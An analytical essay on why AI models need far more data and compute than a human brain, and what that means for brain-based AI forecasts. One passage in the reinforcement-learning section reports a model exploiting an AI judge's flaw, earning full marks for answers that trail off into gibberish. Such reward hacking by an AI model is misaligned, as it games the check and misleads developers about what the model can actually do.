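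Adding pictures hasn't helped so far. No entry in the 2024 track for text and images beat the organisers' baselines, and the only entry in 2025 also scored below them. Charpentier and colleagues think the image data they supplied, which a separate model had already processed, may have held entrants back. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announces a separate competition for models that learn language from several kinds of input, which should provide better evidence soon.

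The fourth round, in 2026, kept the same word limits and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). On 6 May, the best English BLiMP score on its leaderboard was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a paper by one of the entrants. That was lower than GPT-BERT's 86%, but the competition had months left to run.

BabyLM gives models about as many words as a child encounters, but they train with far less computation than a child's brain performs. The organisers' GPT-BERT model for the Strict track has about 120 million parameters, and its training run took about 1e18 FLOP, a millionth of the figure for a lifetime of brain computation. The competition therefore doesn't show whether a model could learn more from the same words if it used far more computation on each.

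### Limited text and ample compute

A developer could spend 1e24 FLOP on 2e8 tokens by training a trillion-parameter model on the whole text about 800 times. With ordinary methods, the model would overfit, memorising the text and getting worse at predicting anything new.

Repeating text stops helping long before 800 passes. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises a 2023 finding that the first four passes are worth almost as much as fresh text, further passes give useful gains up to about 16, and passes after 40 add nothing. Even four passes may be too many for some models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that four is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained on a conventional amount of text, and that larger models should make fewer.

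#### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for better ways to use spare computation. They trained on 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as a person encounters by age 32, and put no limit on compute. They measured success by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

The baseline was the standard approach of repeating the training text and enlarging the model, which soon led to overfitting. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss the approach reached was 3.75.

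They then increased weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and so makes memorising harder. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions (ensembling), which helps because each model picks up somewhat different patterns.

To compare methods, Kim and colleagues calculated how much more text the standard approach would need for the same loss.

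| Method | Data saving in models they trained | Predicted saving with unlimited compute | Predicted loss with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09x (one model of 1.4 billion parameters) | 2.29x | 3.43 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.75x (five models of 1.4 billion parameters) | 5.17x | 3.17 |

The often-quoted 5.17x is thus an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The 3.75x is more solid, although it too depends on a curve fitted to the standard approach. The improvements also carried over to simple question-answering tests, where the best ensemble beat the best standard model by about 9% on average.

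These experiments support the idea that larger models need fewer examples, provided that something keeps them from memorising. With strong weight decay, every increase in size lowered the loss. But a single model of 1.4 billion parameters already achieved most of the reduction in examples that the fitted curve predicts, however large the model, so making a model as large as a brain would not by itself make it learn as a brain does.

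#### How much of the gap this closes

Training the ensemble of five models took roughly 1.3e20 FLOP, if each model made the 16 passes over its training data that the paper's general rule suggests. That is about 10,000 times what a developer following the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would use on the same text. It comes to nearly 7e11 FLOP per distinct token, which is not far below GPT-3's figure but less than a seven-thousandth of the brain's 5e15.

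Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar savings, which they expect to persist at larger scales. If a fivefold saving applied to Llama 3.1 405B, its data gap would shrink from 78,000 times to about 15,000. That would greatly help a developer running out of text, but it would remove less than one order of magnitude from a gap of nearly five.

Kim and colleagues reduced the data needed by much more in an experiment that gave Llama 3.2 3B, a small model Meta had already trained, further training on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models using 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary method using the full 73 billion. The researchers count this as a 17.5x improvement in data efficiency.

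Part of this saving came from a weak baseline, since using smaller batches of text was enough to raise the ordinary method's score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The model had also already been trained on an enormous amount of text before the experiment began. The saving therefore applies to learning a speciality after general training, which is easier than doing the general training with little text.

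Developers can also give a model some preliminary training before it sees any natural language. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats this as an alternative to weight decay and ensembling, which are also ways to use computation when text has run out. It also gives one reason the data gap grew so large. Companies with millions of users often train a smaller model on far more text than would be best if training were the only cost, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The gap is therefore partly due to the cost of running models, and not only to a limit on what they can do.

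### Learning an unfamiliar task

All of these comparisons measure the experience that went into an ability, but not how quickly a trained model can learn something new. In 2020 Cotra noted that, despite various attempts, no model could learn a complex new skill such as a game within several minutes of experience, which people do easily.

A sound comparison would give people and models the same unfamiliar task, the same information and the same number of tries, and make sure the models hadn't trained on anything similar. ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games come closest to this. Fable 5.2 scored 79% on them, far beyond any result Cotra could have pointed to in 2020, but scores depend on the harness, and developers can train their models on similar games before the test. Epoch AI's board-game experiment, which tested older models, produced results less favourable to the models.

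Despite the data gap, current models may be fast learners in one sense. Some of their training text seems to go into learning how to learn, which would explain why BabyLM's small models can't reliably learn from a prompt and large models can. A person acquires the same ability from a fraction of the data, but once a model has it, it may need very little data for each new task.

### Whether one lifetime is a fair unit

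A language model learns much more than any one person does. Llama 3.1 405B can write in several human languages and many programming languages, and can answer questions on law, medicine and engineering. Comparing its training compute with one lifetime of brain computation counts the compute it used to learn all of this, but treats it as if it had learned only what one person learns.

A fairer unit might be the number of lifetimes people would need to learn the same things. That number is less than one per profession, because an accountant and a nurse share most of their upbringing. If 20 years of general development serve for every profession and each then takes 12 years to master, one person would need 1,220 years, or about 38 lifetimes, to master 100 professions. That happens to equal Llama's training compute. If Llama had really mastered 100 professions, it would have used about as much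 compute as a person would need to learn them.

Answering exam questions about a profession is easier than practising it, and even Grok 4, with 12 times as much training compute, failed nearly all of its freelance projects. A model should get credit for breadth only where it has the skill as well as the knowledge, and nobody has a good way to measure how many professions' worth of skill a model has.

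Breadth also explains much less of the data gap. At a typical person's exposure to language, 38 lifetimes come to about 7.6 billion tokens, and Llama was trained on about 2,000 times as many. Even if people took in 3 tokens a second without a break, Llama's training data would be 137 times what they took in over 38 lifetimes.

Narrow systems are further evidence that breadth isn't the main reason for the gap. AlphaStar needed 10,000 lifetimes of experience to learn one game, and OpenAI Five needed 200 lifetimes to learn the team game Dota 2. The models entered in BabyLM mostly learn a single language from the kind of material a child might encounter, but they do worse than a five-year-old on question formation.

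The right unit also depends on what a transformative model would have to know in advance. Cotra's virtual worker can do any remote job, which no 32-year-old can do. A person who takes a new job learns it over the following months. If a model could also learn on the job, developers would need to give it only one good general education, and a single lifetime would be a reasonable standard. Otherwise, it would have to learn every profession during training, and the compute it needs should be compared with the many lifetimes that people spend learning them.

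## Explanations for the efficiency gap

Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 78,000 times as many words as a typical person encounters by age 32. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the brain's estimated lifetime computation, and the model still failed at nearly all the freelance work it was given. Researchers have proposed five main explanations for the gap. The brain may use a better learning algorithm, evolution may have done part of the learning in advance, current models may be too small, developers may be training them on the wrong task, or the brain may compute far more than Carlsmith estimated. Several of these could be true at once, but they imply different results from larger training runs.

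### A different learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, made this case in 2021 in response to Cotra's report. He started from four assumptions:

- Human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm.
- That algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, and not just a new way of arranging or training them.
- People could understand it, although nobody yet knows how it works.
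- Researchers will eventually discover it and use it to build transformative AI.

Byrnes wrote that he didn't fully believe these assumptions and was arguing only for what follows from them. If they hold, the amount of data neural networks need is a poor guide to how much the new algorithm would need, and it should learn from about as much experience as a person does. He thought there was a chance of at least about 25% that developers would be training transformative models on an industrial scale within ten years of understanding the algorithm. He gave similar odds that each training run would cost less than $10 million.

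#### The 1,000-fold penalty

Cotra multiplied the brain's lifetime computation by about 1,000, partly because human technologies tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Byrnes thought this counted the same inefficiency twice, since Carlsmith's estimate already converts the brain's activity into operations on a computer.

He used energy as an example. A computer that performs 5e9 FLOP per joule needs 200 kilowatts to run at 1e15 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. This calculation already uses the efficiency of a real computer, so it makes no sense to multiply the result by another 1,000, to 200 megawatts, on the grounds that human inventions are generally worse than natural ones.

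This is a good objection to the comparison between natural and human technologies, but it doesn't address Cotra's other main reason for a large factor, that existing models need much more experience than people. Byrnes sets that reason aside by assuming that researchers have found the brain's algorithm. His argument therefore supports a low inefficiency factor after such a discovery, but gives no reason to lower it for current methods.

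He expected the factor to fall well below 1 once programmers had spent a few years improving the new algorithm. A programmer who knows what a brain circuit does can often compute the result without simulating the neurons. For example, a circuit of 30 neurons might produce a steady rhythm by passing a wave of activity round a loop, but a computer can produce the same rhythm with one line of code for a sine wave. Chips are also perhaps 10 million times faster than brains, so they can use step-by-step methods that would be too slow in neurons.

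The example is persuasive because people know what a rhythm is, but nobody understands the brain's main learning circuits well enough to tell whether they have similar shortcuts.

#### The cost of a lifetime of computation

If the inefficiency factor were 1, training would be cheap. An NVIDIA H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4e14 useful FLOP/s, which gives

1e24 FLOP ÷ 4e14 FLOP/s = 2.5e9 seconds ≈ 700,000 chip-hours

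At $2 an hour, which is within Epoch AI's range of 2024 rental prices, that is about $1.4 million. Cotra estimated that the same amount of computation cost about $10 million in 2019.

This fall in price matters for the common objection to Byrnes that somebody would have found a much better algorithm by now if one existed. Until recently, only a few large companies could afford experiments that used roughly a human lifetime of brain computation, and they mostly ran these experiments to improve neural networks. Researchers with more unusual ideas have had little chance to test them at that scale.

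#### Learning in parallel

A thousand H100s could perform 1e24 FLOP in about a month, but the model would have to process 32 years of experience in that time. In 2021, Byrnes's worst case was an algorithm that can only process its experiences one after another. A commenter objected that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and similar games, trained in a few hours by playing hundreds or thousands of games at once.

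Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which developers make ten copies of a model like an eight-year-old's brain. For an hour, each copy does something different, such as reading about trucks, watching a programme about baking, or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. He asked whether the developers could then combine everything the copies had learned into one model, as if it had done all ten things itself.

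The commenter saw no reason why animals' learning algorithms couldn't run in copies that learn in parallel and then merge. Animals can't copy and merge themselves, so the commenter argued that their not doing so is no evidence about what their algorithms would allow. Byrnes agreed that parallel learning would help, but thought some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before advanced algebra. He didn't know whether copying could cut 30 years of experience to 15 years or to two. The answer would affect how long training takes more than how much computation it needs.

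#### Byrnes's later writing

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes now expects AI with human ability and speed to need about "one consumer gaming GPU", both to run and to train from scratch. He also expects training to take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of the compute used for Google's PaLM would be 2.5e21 FLOP, or 1/400 of the lifetime figure, and would cost about $3,500 at $2 per GPU-hour.

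Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts with random connections. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, and its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. That design has changed little since humans and chimpanzees diverged, yet it enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes also points out that performance can improve with compute at very different rates under different methods, as it does for transformers and the older LSTM networks. A trend fitted to today's models may therefore not apply to the method that replaces them.

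He doesn't think the long search for such an algorithm proves much. Inventors took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize, though the proof might be short.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) gives the most detailed reply. It argues that known ways of learning from less data mostly use more computation, so the brain's ability to learn from little data is no evidence that AI could be trained with little computation. It also argues that the brain probably has no better way of adjusting its connections than the standard method for training AI models. Neuroscientists have proposed several learning rules that real neurons might follow, but none matches the standard method on large AI models. Those rules have to work with slow, noisy cells that communicate mainly with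 their neighbours, limits that computers don't have.

In the comments, Byrnes answered that his low estimate rests mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, and only partly on how much data it needs. He also proposed a fairer test than comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with a self-driving car's billions of miles. In his test, a general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, and then 30 hours in a car. No existing algorithm would learn to drive this way; if one could, car companies would have used it. This is good evidence that existing algorithms lack something, but it doesn't show that adding the missing part would reduce the compute needed by a factor of thousands.

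If Byrnes is right, larger runs with current methods will bring further improvements but won't close the gap, and the compute needed will drop suddenly once someone finds the right algorithm. He guesses that this is 5 to 25 years away. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which summarises a revision of his introductory series, repeats that language models have major weaknesses in long-term planning and independent work.

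Transformative AI could therefore arrive fairly early even if it requires a new algorithm. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes this point by considering how new the algorithm would have to be. The transformer dates from 2017 and reasoning models from 2024. Another change as large as reasoning models might take only a few years, whereas replacing neural networks altogether would mean abandoning an approach that goes back to the 1950s.

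### A head start from evolution

A newborn brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, while a language model starts from random numbers. Part of a model's training may therefore replace work that evolution did for people. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025). A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth, so it can't have learned this from experience. Karpathy called pre-training "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which a model can learn other things.

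Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei* (2026) that pre-training falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and that what a model learns from its prompt falls between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He admitted that he couldn't fully explain why models need so much more text than people, but guessed that it probably didn't matter. Before either interview, *How does the human brain compare to deep learning* had already suggested that learning during a lifetime might be closer to fine-tuning, the brief extra training that adapts an existing model, than to training from scratch.

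#### Evidence from video games

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) that shows how much people depend on what they already know. The researchers altered a simple video game to hide familiar clues, for instance by drawing meaningful objects as plain blocks and disguising which surfaces a player could stand on. When they hid the main visual clues together, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Most of these changes had little effect on a learning program tested on a smaller, related game, because it had never used those clues.

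However, the players could have learned about ladders and monsters during their lives. The experiment shows that prior knowledge makes people fast learners, but not how much of that knowledge is innate. A commenter on the post cited a more direct test, in which researchers built basic ideas of objects, physics, agents and goals into a program. The program then learned Atari-style games nearly as efficiently as people. Another commenter objected that the program wasn't a deep neural network, so the result might show little about how such networks learn.

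#### The size of the genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can store two bits, so the total is about 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, over a thousand times as much. The brain has around 1.5e14 synapses, and recording even one bit about each synapse would take the capacity of 25,000 genomes.

Evolution therefore can't have passed on anything like a trained model. When Patel raised this problem, Karpathy agreed that the genome doesn't store the brain's connections and said that "some miraculous compression" must be involved. Both thought that evolution had supplied learning algorithms, and that the brain develops many of its abilities by using them during life.

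Evolution may also have supplied goals for those algorithms. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests that the brain has many specific cost functions (measures of error or success that learning tries to improve), each of which trains part of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. Curiosity is a simple example. DeepMind's Agent57 program, which was rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari benchmark. Earlier programs had failed at some of them because points were rare. A drive like curiosity might take very little space in a genome.

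Lee and colleagues (2026) showed that a compact head start can help a language model too. They first trained a model on 160 million tokens from simulated grids whose cells change according to simple rules, so predicting the next state required working out the rule. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Preliminary training on ten times as many tokens of web text helped less. A short program can generate such grids, so a genome could in principle encode something similarly useful. But a 1.6-fold gain is very small compared with a 78,000-fold data gap.

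#### New skills after pre-training

A second difficulty with treating pre-training as a stand-in for evolution is that a pre-trained model should then learn a new job about as easily as a person does. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) argues that it doesn't. AI companies pay hundreds of specialists per skill to write examples and marking schemes, even for ordinary tasks such as turning old documents into neat Word files. A person who knows how to program can learn another programming language with far less teaching.

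Amodei told Patel that Anthropic doesn't build its training tasks to teach every skill separately. He expects models trained on a broad range of tasks to generalise, and compared this to the change from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of stories and did poorly on other text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise.

If this explanation is right, new skills should need less additional training as models are trained more broadly. A developer could then carry out the equivalent of evolution once and reuse the result in many models. A single human lifetime of computation would be too low a standard for training the first model but a reasonable one for later training. Companies' heavy spending on expert data is some evidence so far that new skills are not getting easier to teach, although they might buy the data just because it is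 the fastest way to improve a product.

### Models that are too small

Larger models generally need less data to reach the same performance, so the brain's size may explain why it can learn from little experience. If one synapse is roughly equivalent to one parameter, a brain with 1.5e14 synapses is about 370 times the size of Llama 3.1 405B and about 15 times the size of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters.

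The limits on evolution also differed from those on AI developers. An animal's lifespan limits how much experience it can learn from, but a bigger brain requires only more food. AI developers have had plenty of text but not enough chips, so they have kept their models fairly small.

The best evidence for this explanation is that models can learn quickly from a prompt, but only after training on billions of tokens. A large model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading its instructions once. On this view, even larger models might learn whole jobs from a prompt.

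#### How much data a larger model saves

The curves that developers use to plan training runs suggest a limit. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) modelled a language model's loss as

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. E is the error that no model could avoid. The middle term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for too little data.

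If the two exponents are about equal, a developer gets the lowest loss for a given amount of compute when the two penalties are also about equal. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so its data penalty could double without raising the loss. With exponents of about 0.3, this allows a developer to cut the data by a factor of

2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10

Patel cites this tenfold limit in his essay and concludes that people must be on a different curve. The experiments by Kim and colleagues also suggest that size alone does little to close the gap.

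Saving data this way would also take much more compute. Training a dense model with 1.5e14 parameters on a tenth of Llama's text, or 1.56e12 tokens, would take 6 × 1.5e14 × 1.56e12, or about 1.4e27 FLOP. That is 37 times Llama's training compute, for a similar loss. A brain-sized model trained in the usual way would still need thousands of times as many words as a person, and more compute than any run with a public estimate.

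#### Whether the curve applies to brains

The formula describes models trained with ordinary methods, and larger models might behave differently under other methods. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training extremely large networks on small, varied, carefully filtered datasets, updating their weights by much more than usual at each step. In theory, this would push a network past solutions that memorise its examples and towards ones that generalise, as people do. If the method worked at scale, the tenfold limit would no longer apply.

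Self-driving cars are better evidence that model size matters, because the model has to fit in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters if each takes four bits. The human brain has several thousand times as many synapses. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that this difference in size is probably the main reason Tesla and Waymo have needed so many miles of driving.

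In the comments, its author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person. Two years is far more driving than a learner gets, but much less than an 18-year-old's total experience. Nobody has run the experiment, and Byrnes thinks a larger model wouldn't be enough.

If model size is the main problem, scaling should keep improving models without any new discovery. Another commenter expects that within three to five years data centres will be able to handle models with a quadrillion parameters, about seven times the brain's number of synapses. By then, models should need noticeably less data, and less than a tenth as much if size explains much of the gap.

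### The wrong training task

A language model spends most of its training predicting the next token in text that people wrote. It gets immediate feedback on each prediction, but none on whether a plan succeeded months later. People act, see what happens and can look for information they need. This difference may explain why models learn to answer questions much sooner than they learn to do jobs.

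#### What reinforcement learning can teach

Developers try to fix this with reinforcement learning, but Karpathy considers the usual method terribly inefficient. A model might attempt a mathematics problem a hundred times and reach the right answer in three. Training then makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including mistakes that happened not to affect the answer. He compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt produces only one small piece of information about what to do differently. A person would review a solution and decide which parts had worked.

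Giving credit for each step would teach the model more, but judging a partial solution is difficult. Developers can use another language model as the judge, but the model in training may learn to exploit its mistakes. Karpathy described a model that appeared to solve every problem perfectly because the judge gave full marks to answers that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh".

#### Little learning after release

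Most models also stop learning once training ends. They can use what is in the prompt, but their parameters don't change. Patel calculated that training a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits per token in its parameters, while reading a prompt stores about 320 kilobytes per token in temporary memory, about 35 million times as much. The model can therefore work well with a document in its prompt, but it loses that information when the prompt is gone.

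Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares language models with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the cortex changes gradually. Language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus, and many researchers consider this a major obstacle to general AI. Byrnes argued in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that imitating people can't teach a model to keep learning. A commenter disagreed, citing Sakana AI's quick method for turning a document into a small update to a model's parameters.

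Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the problem is fundamental. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, he said models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he predicted that another 100-fold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what models can do. He also said, based on Twitter posts, that companies now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Poor generalisation could result from the wrong training task, a flawed algorithm, or the lack of an evolutionary head start.

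#### Learning inside a model of the world

Systems that learn to predict the results of their own actions provide better evidence that the task matters. Such a system can practise in its own simulation, so it needs less experience of the real environment. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained one called Dreamer 4 on 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play. It learned to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of steps, without playing the real game during training. It did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data.

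EfficientZero V2 (2024), which also plans with a learned model, played 26 Atari games for about two hours each. Its median score was 1.29 times the human level, but it scored lower than people on 11 of the games, mostly those that reward patient exploration. In Private Eye, for example, it scored 100 points, while people scored about 70,000.

These systems replace some real experience with simulated experience, which takes computation. Byrnes therefore doubts that they learn as efficiently as people in the sense that matters here. His example is AlphaZero, which played 40 million games against itself. Even if it had learned the rules from only 100 real games and imagined the rest, he would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learns. A person who replays a memory or imagines a chess game usually stops paying attention to the world, so imagined practice uses up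 some of the limited time a person has for real experience.

Language models also have trouble learning from their own reflections. Karpathy thinks people learn from a book mostly by thinking about it and discussing it, and he would like models to do the same. But when he asks a model for ten reflections on a chapter, they are nearly the same. Training a model on too many of these reflections makes the model worse.

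Amodei sees less need for a change of direction. He says that performance on a wide range of tasks improves steadily with more reinforcement learning, much as text prediction improved with more pre-training, and that skills learned on tasks with checkable answers already carry over to other tasks. The rapid improvement of models since 2024 partly supports him, because much of it came from new post-training methods. It is also evidence that the training task had been holding models back.

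If this explanation is right, a bigger pre-training run by itself will do little to improve performance on long, open-ended work. A better training method could improve it greatly without increasing total compute, as the methods of 2024 did for mathematics and programming. Learning continuously in a simulated world might require more compute than current training, even if it needed much less data.

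### A brain estimate that is too low

The remaining possibility is that AI training hasn't clearly passed a human lifetime of brain computation. For Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP to be less than one lifetime, the brain would have to run at more than 5e17 FLOP/s. That is about 500 times the central estimate, or 5 million FLOP/s per neuron with roughly 1e11 neurons.

There is some evidence that a neuron does more than add up its inputs. Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) built a detailed simulation of one type of cortical neuron and found that an artificial network trained to reproduce its behaviour needed five to eight layers to do so well. If all of that complexity matters to thinking, counting a few operations for each signal at a synapse leaves out most of the brain's computation.

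The experiment doesn't establish that every detail of a neuron's behavior matters. Byrnes notes that engineers use a model with 22 parameters to describe the physics of a transistor, but in a computer the transistor only has to switch on and off. A network trained to copy every detail of a neuron may reproduce much that has no effect on what the brain can do. The researchers also didn't test how many real neurons it would take to imitate an artificial network, and that number might be large too.

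The brain's energy use casts doubt on the very highest estimates of its computation. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3e-21 joules at body temperature, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7e21 erasures a second. Ordinary arithmetic erases many bits per operation, so a brain using it could hardly perform the equivalent of Dettmers's 1e21 FLOP every second. His figure could still be right as the amount of computation needed to imitate the brain on a computer, if the computer needed many operations to reproduce one simple physical event in a cell.

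A higher estimate of the brain's computation would remove the puzzle about compute, but people would still learn from far fewer words than models do. The extra computation could help explain that difference only if the brain uses it to learn more from each experience. Developers would then need methods that use computation in the same way.

On this view, nothing special should have happened when training runs passed 1e24 FLOP. Models should keep improving as compute grows, and their failure to match people so far is no sign of a missing algorithm. Byrnes's low estimate of the brain's computation would instead make current models look even less efficient.

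### Observations that would favour each explanation

An improvement in performance alone can't distinguish these explanations, because all five allow for one. Telling them apart also requires knowing how much data and compute the improvement took, and whether it came from a larger model, a new method or a better head start.

| Explanation | Would favour it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
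| Different learning algorithm | A new method matches a leading model with a hundredth of both the data and the compute | Gradual changes to current methods close most of the data gap |
| Head start from evolution | A compact set of built-in goals or preliminary exercises cuts later data needs many times over, or broadly trained models learn new jobs from as few examples as people | Each new skill continues to need hundreds of experts, however broad the earlier training |
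| Models too small | Data needs fall by much more than ten times as models approach 1e14 parameters | A brain-sized model still needs thousands of times as many words as a person |
| Wrong training task | With the same size and pre-training, a model trained on long-term results and able to keep its memories learns a job over several months | Models with lasting memory and practice in simulated worlds still generalise much worse than people |
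| Brain estimate too low | Neuroscientists find that reproducing what a well-understood circuit does takes hundreds of times as much computation as Carlsmith's method predicts | A simulation at or below Carlsmith's central rate reproduces an animal's full range of behaviour |

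## What the case shows about forecasting AI from brain compute

Forecasters have used compute anchors to estimate how much compute AI will need, to set bounds on when it could arrive, and to measure progress in a common unit. The estimates have a poor record, and the bounds have not yet been seriously tested. The common unit has held up better, but comparing a new training run with an old estimate requires choosing a rate of algorithmic progress, and that choice can change the result by a factor of a million.

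### Moravec's forecast for 2010

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the whole brain performs about 1e13 operations per second. He based this on the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best. He then extended a graph of past computing power to project that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010, and forecast human-level AI for about the same year.

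Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that supercomputers had reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed by 2008, on schedule, yet human-level AI did not follow. An error in that estimate can't easily explain the miss. In the essay, which is written as a dialogue, an imaginary Moravec argues that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would delay AI by only about seven years. Sixteen years have passed since 2010, more than twice that delay.

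Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at a given level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of computing power but no way to estimate the other two.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, write in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that the early brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record compared with what most people probably expected at the time. Karnofsky, in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, calls Moravec's forecast impressive for a technology that nobody had a plan to build.

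Both judgements depend on when human-level AI arrives, which we can only forecast. If it arrives in 2030, Moravec will have been 20 years too early on a 22-year forecast. His forecast would still have been better than dismissing the idea, but not much use for planning. In 1999, Moravec changed his date to 2040.

### Yudkowsky's objection to biological quantities

Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with more elaborate numbers. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Yudkowsky's main analogy in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary of the dispute. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. Such a forecast is obviously silly because people know that bodies and chips use energy very differently. They don't know how brains or future AI systems use computation, and Yudkowsky argued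 that this ignorance is no reason to expect both to use similar amounts of it.

Alexander added his own example of a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space, and so forecasts spaceships for the year when ships will be as big as the Moon. With some convenient rounding, his forecast is 2052, the same as Cotra's median.

Yudkowsky also gave reasons why a machine might need less computation than a brain. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of operations at once. A fast chip could do some of the same work in sequence with fewer operations in total. Neurons are also noisy, and by his estimate the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics requires for its computation. If he is right, some methods could match the brain with less computation than it uses, though a clumsy method could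 need far more.

Karnofsky answered that there was much better reason to pay attention to compute than to power. He said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI performance rose steadily with the power used for computation, if AI had reached insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power, and if nobody had a better measure. He thought the evidence for compute did fit this pattern.

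Events since 2021 support Karnofsky's view that compute is worth tracking, since developers have continued to get better models by using more of it. But compute can track progress without showing how much is needed. Training runs of up to 500 times the lifetime figure have not produced transformative AI, so Yudkowsky's objection is strong against anyone who infers the required amount directly from the brain.

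### Karnofsky's bounds

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI the way Cotra's calculation assumes, through a single enormous run of trial and error. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy first and bring in the money and data for broader ones.

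Karnofsky valued the calculation because it indicates roughly when a lack of computing power should stop being the obstacle. On Cotra's assumptions, developers in 2060 could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain, on tasks that take a vast amount of computation to attempt even once. By 2100 they could afford as much computation as all animals performed during evolution. If brute force can work at all, somebody should have succeeded by then, either with brute force or with a method that needs less computation. Karnofsky based his own estimates on this reasoning, along with a range outside which he would find another person's view hard to understand.

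| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he found reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

Karnofsky deliberately lowered his probability of transformative AI by 2060 to 50% because he thought people who forecast something so extraordinary bear some burden of proof. He said he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then, which on most subjects would mean a probability of 60–65%.

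Yudkowsky anticipated the idea of an upper bound and argued that it holds only if brute force can produce a human-level mind. He suspected that it couldn't. He guessed that a greatly enlarged GPT model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Models have since gone well past GPT-4, which counts against his guess but doesn't disprove it, because he was talking about the exact GPT design and the training methods of the time, and much of the later progress came from new kinds of post-training. Karnofsky had claimed only that something not too far from the GPT design was a strong contender, and today's models fit that description.

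None of Karnofsky's dates has passed, so nobody can say yet whether his bounds were good. Fast growth could bring the test forward. With algorithms improving 3x a year, Grok 4 had about 1.2e29 effective FLOP in July 2025. If effective compute grew 10.7x a year from there, developers would pass the medians of Cotra's more demanding anchors on these dates:

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Date passed |
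|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | late 2030 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | early 2034 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | early 2037 |

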